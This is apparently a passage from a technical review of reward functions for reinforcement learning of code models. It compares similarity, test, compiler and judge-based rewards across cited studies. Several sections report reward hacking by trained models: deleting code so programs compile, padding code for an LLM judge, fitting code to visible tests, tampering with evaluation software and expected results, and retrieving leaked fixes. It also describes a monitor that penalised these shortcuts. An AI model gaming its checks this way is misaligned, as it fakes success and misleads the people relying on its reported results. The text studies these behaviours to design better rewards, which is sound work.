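The clearest documented case of a model hacking a simple code rule involves compilation. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to repair C++ programs that didn't compile. A larger language model judged whether each repair was genuine, meaning it fixed the error and kept the program's original function. In the standard setup, a genuine fix earned 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it compiled. The researchers then varied how much of the reward depended on the judge.

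| Training | Compiles (%) | Genuine fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| SFT | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| RL, no reward from the judge | 97.0 | 0.9 |
| RL, 0.1 from the judge | 33.5 | 27.6 |
| RL, 0.5 from the judge | 81.9 | 70.8 |
| RL, 0.9 from the judge | 81.1 | 69.4 |

Without the judge, the model got almost every program to compile but properly repaired almost none. Of the programs that compiled, 96% did so because the model had deleted code. A developer who looked only at the compile rate would have picked this model as the best in the table.

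The judge is imperfect. It agreed with five human experts on 100 repairs with an F1 of 0.602, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.592). It also supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the 70.8% may be somewhat too high. Neither weakness could explain a drop from 49.9% to 0.9%. The poor result with a weight of 0.1 is harder to interpret, because the model got worse on both measures, and Sun and colleagues offer no explanation.

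A similarity reward would discourage a model from deleting most of a program, since the result would be far from the reference. It would do much less to discourage deleting one difficult line. Leaving out a 40-character line from an otherwise perfect 1,000-character program lowers the similarity by only 0.04.

In a different kind of task, a similarity reward gave no credit for a hack that another reward scored highly. In *STAR*, Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained small models for function calling, where the model selects a function and fills in its arguments. In one of their examples, the model has already looked up San Francisco's airport, and the user asks for its code and number of runways. The reference response answers directly, but the model repeats the lookup. A rival reward based on SWiRL, which rates individual steps, gives this redundant call full marks because it is a valid response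 to the question. STAR's reward gives it 0 because the reference contains no call to match.

STAR's formula also penalizes extra calls when the reference contains a call. It divides the total similarity of the matched calls by the number of distinct calls across the model's response and the reference, so one perfect call plus one unnecessary call earns 0.5. Ni and colleagues give one worked example of the hack and do not say how often it occurred.

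A language model that judges code by reading it can reward padding. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes training models to build web pages and scoring them with a language model that looked at the source code and screenshots. The trained models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. With a judge that operated the page in a browser, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

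Adding a second reward can also give the model a new way to raise its score without doing the task. An unrelated paper that shares ReCode's name, *ReCode: Reinforcing Code Generation with Reasoning-Process Rewards* (2025), adds a reward for good reasoning to one for working code. When the model could earn the reasoning reward even when its code failed, its coding performance declined.

### Little direct evidence for similarity rewards

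Hardly any published work documents a model hacking a text-similarity reward for code. Shen and colleagues guarded against unchanged drafts, but their task was translation, and the precaution doesn't show that the hack occurred. The scarcity of reports is weak evidence of safety, because the hack is easy to overlook. An unchanged or barely changed program gets a high similarity score and looks like an ordinary near miss, so it is harder to notice than deleted code.

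Checking for reward hacking requires a measure that the training didn't use. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added an automatic code-quality score to the reward, then asked people to compare solutions from models trained with and without it. People preferred the model trained with the quality score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, so the higher scores reflected a difference that people could see. ReCode's evaluation with tests serves a similar purpose, but it uses a different task from the one in training, so it would not reveal copying on the training task.

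Hacking can also spread between tasks. *SimHack* (2026) estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one programming problem increases hacking on others, and ranks training problems by that effect. The hacks most likely to spread were not simply the most frequent failures. If copying spreads the same way, a few long snippets that need only tiny updates could encourage it across the dataset. No experiment has tested this for similarity rewards.

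### Hacking of test-based rewards

Tests check what code does, so an unchanged copy of the old code fails if the tests cover the update. But an agent working in a real software project might interfere with the tests or find the existing fix. After closing several known leaks, the Qwen Team reviewed records of one of its models working on training tasks. The table shows some of the behaviors the team found. Overall, the model passed the tests in 59.99% of its attempts.

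| Behavior | Share of attempts (%) | Passed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| Retrieving the solution or traces of it | 4.32 | 72.34 |
| Tampering with the expected test results | 3.69 | 47.29 |

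Retrieving the solution was most clearly associated with success. The low pass rates for tampering don't prove that tampering is useless, since a model may tamper mainly on tasks it can't solve.

The team then added a monitor to the training that checked the full record of each attempt for suspicious behavior and penalized the model when it found any. Another agent regularly reviewed new attempts so that the monitor could learn to recognize new shortcuts. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

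| Share of attempts (%) | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |
| Any shortcut detected | 37.76 | 1.31 |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, while the rate of passes without a detected shortcut rose by 20 points. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the unmonitored model's passes involved a shortcut. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high during training even as performance without shortcuts declined.

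These figures probably overstate the improvement. The model trained against the same monitor that later counted its shortcuts, so any shortcut the monitor missed counts as a legitimate pass. The comparison also treats every flagged pass as a failure, although the unmonitored model could have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models search for a known fix even when they cannot find it. Nine models each attempted 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM three times, with network access blocked and later versions of the code removed. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, mostly on the harder tasks, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The detection system flagged Claude Opus 4.8 on one task, but Gui considers its actions there ordinary engineering work.

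Gui concludes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui observed only finished models, not their training. Gui also left out OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen models for technical reasons.

Incorrect patches that pass the tests are a separate problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 2.3% of a sample of rewarded attempts in Open-SWE-Traces, an NVIDIA dataset, were wrong fixes. This figure is not comparable with the Qwen Team's 28.57%, because a retrieved solution is usually correct and would not count as a wrong fix, and some wrong fixes are ordinary errors that the tests missed. Adding tests automatically is unreliable, since 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote for the audit rejected the reference solution.

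### Finding or remembering the reference

With a similarity reward, the model has no tests to alter. In ReCode and SWE-RL, the model also had no project to search, because it received a prompt and wrote a single reply. Those setups therefore rule out most of the behaviors that the Qwen Team and Gui observed.

If the model can obtain the reference solution, a similarity reward is more vulnerable than a test reward because it gives full marks only to a copy, while tests score a copy and an independently written correct solution the same. Suppose a group contains one copy of the reference and three independently written correct patches, each with a similarity of 0.6 to the reference. Under a test reward, all four pass, so there is no update. Under a similarity reward, the copy gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other patches gets −0.58.

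Training environments do leak reference solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, during early training and evaluation, models used existing implementations and fixes left in their environments. The researchers removed this material and protected the test files. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar cleaning, along with grading in a separate environment and a language-model judge that gives zero reward to the hacks it detects. Removing leaked solutions would be at least as important for an agent rewarded for similarity to a reference, but protecting the tests would be irrelevant because they don't affect its reward.

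Cleaning the environment doesn't stop a model from recalling fixes it saw in pre-training. SWE-RL's references are public patches, which a model may have seen there, and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Gui counts recall as honest work, which is reasonable when judging whether an agent broke the rules. Recall still matters in training, because a similarity reward favors reproducing the original patch over working out a different fix.

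ReCode's references are less likely to appear in pre-training data, since GPT-4 wrote them for the project. But the models saw each task several times during ReCode's training, so they could have memorized some references, which would raise the reward without making the models better at migration. The gains on CodeUpdateArena show that the models learned more than the training answers, but measuring how much of the rise in reward came from memorization would require testing them on unseen migration tasks.

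## Similarity combined with or replaced by other checks

Text similarity overrates near-copies and underrates unusual solutions, so a developer can add a second check to the reward or replace similarity with a different reward. Several research groups have compared such options using the same model and data. Similarity alone usually ranked near the bottom, although some of the gaps are too small to trust.

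### Five rewards on short programs

Ouyang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used GRPO to train two conventional models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Seed-Coder 8B, and two diffusion models, DiffuCoder 7B and Dream-Coder 7B, on 1,438 hard programming problems. Each problem had a reference solution and tests, so they could apply all five rewards to the same problems.

Their similarity reward gives 30% of its weight to runs of one to three tokens and 70% to a comparison of the two syntax trees, rather than using edit similarity. The tree comparison uses depth and how often each kind of node and each parent-child pair occurs. These counts ignore variable names and order. In the addition example, the tree part gives the correct `return b + a` 1.00, the wrong `return a - b` about 0.95 and the correct `return sum((a, b))` about 0.81. This corrects one of edit similarity's misrankings, but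 only because addition gives the same result in either order. If the reference were `return a - b`, the wrong `return b - a` would also get 1.00.

The table shows how much each reward changed the average of five benchmark scores, in percentage points. The benchmarks are HumanEval, HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench, MBPP (another set of short Python problems), and MBPP+, which adds extra tests to MBPP.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
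|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Syntax | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Static checking | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Execution | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

The similarity reward raised nine of the 20 scores, lowered ten and left one unchanged, about what one would expect from a reward with no reliable effect. It lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval+ score from 84.1% to 79.9%, a loss of seven problems, while the execution reward raised that score to 85.4%, a gain of two. Similarity raised Seed-Coder's MBPP+ score from 71.2% to 73.0%, about seven of 378 problems, and no other reward improved that score. Ouyang and colleagues ran each combination of model and reward only once, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

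The difficulty of the training problems also seems to matter. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder with the similarity reward on easy problems instead, it scored 85.4% on HumanEval+, slightly above the untrained model. With medium problems it scored 84.8%. They suggest that on harder problems, a program that looks like the reference is more likely to still be wrong. This would fit ReCode's better results, because library updates are short tasks with few reasonable answers. DiffuCoder does not follow this pattern. Its HumanEval score was highest after similarity training on the hard problems, although the same training cut its LiveCodeBench score from 13.4% to 7.1%.

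### The case for static checking

Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checking, which scores code with Pylint, as an alternative to running tests. It needs neither tests nor a reference solution, and it raised 15 of the 20 scores, while execution raised 12. Dream-Coder improved on all five benchmarks, and its HumanEval+ score rose from 64.6% to 68.9%.

On Qwen2.5-Coder, however, static checking lowered the HumanEval+ score more than similarity did. The score fell from 84.1% to 78.7%, or nine problems, though the MBPP score rose from 82.5% to 86.2%. Pylint checks code without any information about the task, so it can only train a model to avoid general faults and poor style. A model that rarely makes such mistakes has little to learn from it, which may be why the two diffusion models, which started with much lower scores, gained the most.

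Training time fell and scores improved mostly for different models. Training without tests takes about half as long only for the conventional models, and of those only Seed-Coder improved on average, by 0.6 points.

### Adding rewards together or in stages

Rewarding DiffuCoder for valid syntax alone did the clearest harm in the study. Its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%, or 26 fewer problems solved, and its other four scores fell too. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking but did not check the programs for it.

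They also suggest that diffusion models are more sensitive to the choice of reward because their output has a fixed length, but the experiment can't establish this because other settings differed too. The diffusion models could write only 256 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others, their clipping range was wider, and their advantages were not divided by the standard deviation. Dream-Coder had the same settings as DiffuCoder and lost only 0.2 points under the syntax reward, so DiffuCoder's collapse is not typical of diffusion models.

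Developers often add several rewards into one score, which can hide differences in correctness. Suppose format, syntax, static checking and the share of tests passed each count for up to 1. A program that gets full marks on the first three but passes only half the tests gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. A program that passes every test but loses half a point on static checking, with a Pylint score of 5 out of 10, also gets 3.5, so GRPO treats the two as equally good.

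Ouyang and colleagues instead used a staged schedule, which began with the format reward, then moved on to syntax, static checking and finally execution. The model advanced to the next reward once its recent average on the current one passed a threshold. The table again shows the average change over the five test scores. The staged runs used a threshold of 0.8.

| Rewards | Qwen2.5-Coder | DiffuCoder |
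|---|---|---|
| Execution alone | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Format, syntax and execution, added | +1.1 | −7.4 |
| The same three, in stages | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Format, syntax, static checking and execution, added | 0.0 | −3.8 |
| The same four, in stages | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| All five, including similarity, added | +1.0 | −3.2 |

Staging helped DiffuCoder a great deal, but mainly by avoiding the damage that adding the rewards had done. Static checking alone gave this model a better result (+1.6) than any mixture. For Qwen2.5-Coder, staging helped with four rewards but not with three. With three, the staged runs scored higher on HumanEval and HumanEval+ but lower on the other three benchmarks, although the paper describes an improvement on most benchmarks with both three and four rewards. No mixture did better than execution alone on this model.

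The last row gives some idea of what similarity adds to other rewards. With similarity added to four other rewards, Qwen2.5-Coder solved five more HumanEval+ problems but did slightly worse on the other benchmarks except HumanEval. DiffuCoder's average rose by 0.6 points. No run in the study combined only similarity and execution, the mixture Masud and colleagues recommend when tests are sparse, and none of the staged schedules included similarity.

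### A reward model trained on labelled patches

Another way to avoid running tests during training is to train a second model to predict whether a patch works. *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen et al., 2025) did this for bug fixing. Its reward model takes the issue, the file and a proposed patch as input. It learned from 56,797 patches for 1,889 issues, each patch labeled by whether it resolved its issue. The reward model was then used to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on about 29,400 issues. Labeling the patches still normally requires running tests, but only for a small share of the issues.

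Their training also differed from SWE-RL in using REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and in often including earlier attempts in the prompt so that the model would learn to improve on them. To see which part of the reward mattered, they trained versions with the reward model alone, the string similarity of Wei and colleagues alone, and both. The table shows averages over three trials on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, where the model received the files that needed changing.

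| Training | Issues fixed | Valid patches | Fixed, of valid patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 137.0 | 427 | 32 |
| RL, string similarity | 140.7 | 478 | 29 |
| RL, reward model | 171.0 | 404 | 42 |
| RL, both | 179.3 | over 470 | 38 |

Training with string similarity produced 51 more valid patches but fewer than four more fixes. This supports the view that much of SWE-RL's improvement came from learning the format. Zeng and colleagues' starting model already wrote valid patches for 85% of the issues, so it had much less to learn about the format than the untrained Llama model in SWE-RL. The result is harder to reconcile with SWE-RL's comparison of rewards, where training with similarity led to 29 more fixed issues than training with exact match. Zeng and colleagues did not test exact match, and their model, data and algorithm all differed from SWE-RL's.

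The reward model fixed 34 more issues than SFT, a gap far larger than the variation between trials. It also produced 23 fewer valid patches, which suggests that it didn't penalize malformed patches enough. Adding similarity corrected this and fixed eight more issues. That gain is small enough to be chance, but a real improvement is plausible because an invalid patch can't fix anything.

The similarity term in the full system was zero unless the patch followed the edit format, parsed as Python and passed Flake8, another static checker. A simple bonus for passing those checks might have worked just as well, but Zeng and colleagues do not report trying one.

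Their timings give a rough idea of how long each check takes, although they come from choosing among finished patches, not from training. Generating ten patches and picking one took 18.1 seconds per issue with the reward model and 92.8 seconds with tests. The reward model's choices became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad patch that the model scores too highly. Reinforcement learning searches for such patches in the same way. A fixed rule also has blind spots, but a developer can predict them by reading the rule.

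### A language model that compares two patches

*Nemotron-Cascade* keeps the reference patch but replaces the character comparison with a language model's opinion. A 72-billion-parameter model, Kimi-Dev-72B, reads the reference and the generated patch and answers whether they do the same thing. The score is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", so it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The full reward is

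$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch matches the reference exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if the patch leaves the code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if the patch does not parse} \\ P(\text{yes}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line deals with the simplest hack, which is returning the original code. But copies still get a positive advantage if all the other patches in the group fail to parse.

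The table compares the judge's results with those for lexical similarity. The starting model was the same 14-billion-parameter model, and only the last line of the rule changed. The table shows the average percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that the model fixed, and the percentage that it fixed at least once in four runs. Scores below 0.5 are considered low.

| Reward | Right files supplied | Retrieved files | Retrieved files, at least once in four |
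|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Lexical similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Lexical similarity, low scores set to 0 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Judge | 43.0 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Judge, low scores set to 0 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

With retrieved files, the judge leads plain lexical similarity by 1.1 points, or between five and six issues per run, and leads the version with a cut-off by 0.7 points. A separate experiment in the same paper kept the judge and changed only the maximum length of the training prompts, and the result with retrieved files ranged from 41.5% to 42.7%. That 1.2-point spread, from a setting unrelated to the reward, is about as large as the judge's lead over plain similarity, so these leads are little evidence that the judge is a better reward.

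The judge led in every column when neither reward had a cut-off, so it may well be slightly better. But lexical similarity raised scores by 2.4 points, compared with the judge's 3.5, without a 72-billion-parameter model. In the final training runs, each step produced 2,048 patches (128 prompts with 16 rollouts each), and the judge had to evaluate every patch that the first three lines of the rule didn't settle. Those runs raised three models' scores by 3.5 to 5.6 points, but they used more rollouts than the comparison, and the researchers do not report a lexical run at the same settings.

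The final system still used lexical similarity, but only to select training problems. The researchers removed easy problems by keeping only those where fewer than four of eight sampled patches had a similarity above 0.5. They also required at least one of eight patches from the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 to have a similarity above zero. A rough score is adequate here because misjudging a problem only makes the dataset slightly worse and doesn't train the model toward a wrong answer.

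### Comparing the structure of programs

Structural measures try to get some of a judge's tolerance for different wording from a fixed rule. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair security flaws in C and C++. Large collections of such flaws rarely come with tests or a working build. The reward is 0 for a patch that does not parse and otherwise the mean of four similarities:

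$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\text{BLEU} + \text{Sim}_{\text{tree}} + \text{Sim}_{\text{data}} + \text{Sim}_{\text{control}}\big)$$

The first three resemble the parts of CodeBLEU. The fourth compares control-flow graphs, which have a node for each statement and an arrow from it to every statement that can run next, so a loop appears as a cycle. Counting the exact number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other takes too long during training, so the program gives each node a label that summarizes its neighbours, repeats this a few times so that each label covers more of the graph, and compares how often each label occurs in the two graphs.

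In the function that counts readings within a range, renaming the counter doesn't change the shape of either graph, so a comparison that ignores names shouldn't lower the score. Writing `<` instead of `<=` doesn't change the shapes either, so the buggy version gets full marks on both. The one-line version with `sum` has no separate loop body or branch, so its control flow looks quite different from the reference. Structural similarity therefore removes the penalty for superficial changes, but it still overrates a small bug and underrates a different method, which are more serious errors.

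The tree and data-flow scores also do not penalize extra code, because they measure what share of the reference's pieces appear in the patch. Only BLEU and the control-flow score discourage padding.

Yang and colleagues report that replacing a BLEU-only reward with the full reward raised CodeBLEU by 7.67%, or roughly 2.5 points on a scale of 100. This is weak evidence, because three of the four quantities in the full reward are also parts of CodeBLEU, so the score would be expected to rise. The model trained with the full reward also seems to have started from the BLEU-trained model, in which case it had more training.

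Four people with experience in software security also rated 309 repairs from 1 to 5 by how close each was in meaning to the reference. SeCuRepair's patches scored at least 3 in 58% of cases, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 20% for VulMaster, an earlier repair model. Only 10% of SeCuRepair's patches scored 5. The study supports the system as a whole, but it did not include a version trained with BLEU alone, so it doesn't show that the structural reward was responsible. When a variable in the input was renamed, SeCuRepair's CodeBLEU fell by 3.4% and VulMaster's by 14.8%, but the two systems differ in much more than their reward, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the structural reward either.

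Yang and colleagues reject language models as judges for this task, citing research in which even strong models had trouble telling a vulnerable function from its patched version. Judging is easier in *Nemotron-Cascade*, where the model compares a patch with a known fix and does not have to find the flaw itself. The objection still partly applies to security, where a fix may be a single changed comparison that a judge could overlook.

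Structure can also help when there is no reference. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to cope with badly worded requests. The model first cleans up the request and writes 64 programs for it. A script standardizes the names the programs define, groups programs with identical syntax trees, and takes one from the largest group as a stand-in reference. The model then writes 32 programs for the original request. Half of each program's reward comes from its similarity to the stand-in, and the rest from having extractable code and not repeating itself.

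The similarity part is the average of edit similarity and the overlap between the two token sets. It scores the correct `return b + a` (0.92) higher than the wrong `return a - b` (0.76), but like the tree counts, it would wrongly give a high score to a subtraction with its operands swapped. The paper reports improved pass rates for models of 1.3 to 32 billion parameters. The method depends on the most common program being right, because if most of the 64 programs contain the same mistake, training makes it more common.

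### Repairs with a compiler but no tests

Some projects can compile a patch but have no tests for it. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this weak feedback, because compiling is necessary for a correct repair but doesn't guarantee one. Li, Su and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder agent on 1,110 build failures and evaluated it on another 400.

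Their reward gives 0.5 if the code compiles and another 0.5 if a language model, Kimi-K2.5, finds the patch functionally equivalent to the developer's repair. The judge reads the patch only if it compiles. When they rewarded compilation alone, the share of patches that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, and the share of correct repairs did not improve. Sun and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this failure, in which nearly everything compiled because the model had deleted code.

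After 239 steps with the two-part reward, Li and colleagues continued training in three ways. The table shows results on the 400 evaluation tasks.

| Continued with | Compiles | Compiles and equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 only if both conditions hold | 337 | 190 |
| Two-part reward | 345 | 192 |
| Two-part reward and step scores | 359 | 212 |

Partial credit for compiling kept slightly more patches compiling but barely changed the number of correct repairs. Similarly, partial credit for passing some of the tests didn't reliably help on programming problems. The step scores made a larger difference and shortened the agent's average attempt from 23.5 steps to 17.0.

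A language model produces these scores by rating each step of an attempt from 0 to 1 for whether it moved toward the repair or uncovered useful information. The ratings change only how strongly the update affects each step, not the advantage of the attempt as a whole. Suppose a successful attempt has three steps of equal length, rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by the average gives weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the update reinforces the highest-rated step three times as strongly as the lowest-rated one. When an attempt has a negative advantage, the weights are reversed so that the lowest-rated step gets the largest penalty.

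The gain of 20 tasks comes from one run of each kind. Because there are no tests, the measure of success depends partly on a model's judgement, and some of the gain could come from patches that the judge rates higher without being more correct.

Li and colleagues cut each developer's repair down to the smallest part that still made the build succeed, which removed unrelated changes from the reference. This preparation step would help any reward that uses a reference. It requires a working build for each task, but only once rather than for every rollout.

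### What each check needs and which errors it removes

| Check | Needs | Cost | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | a parser | negligible | credit for code that cannot run | any valid but wrong program |
| Static checking | an analysis tool | low | credit for some likely crashes, such as undefined names | a tidy answer to a different task |
| Text similarity | a reference | low | credit for answers unrelated to the task | high scores for near-copies with a bug, low scores for other correct methods |
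| Structural similarity | a reference and a parser | low | penalties for layout and some renaming | mostly the same as text similarity |
| Trained reward model | a labelled set of good and bad patches | moderate, plus the labelling | low scores for correct patches unlike the reference | mistakes on unfamiliar patches |
| Model judge | a reference and a capable model | high for a check that runs no code | low scores for equivalent patches in different words | the judge's own mistakes |
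| Compiler | a working build | moderate to high | credit for code that does not build | shortcuts such as deleted code |
| Tests | tests and a working environment | about twice the training time on short problems, often more on real projects | credit for wrong behaviour that the tests cover | behaviour that no test covers |

Unlike a text comparison, a check that runs code can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a build timing out or running out of memory. Li and colleagues exclude such attempts from training because GRPO would otherwise count them as failures and penalize whatever the model had written.

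One way to combine checks is to use a fast one as a gate, so that an output that fails it gets a fixed low score and the slower check never runs. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses parsing this way, as does ReCode, where the syntax check added about two points. A gate saves computation and, unlike adding scores, prevents a wrong program from making up for failed tests by being tidy. But early in training, most outputs may fail the gate and get the same score. Li and colleagues compromise by giving half credit for compiling, which still separates patches that build from those that don't when no patch in the group is correct.
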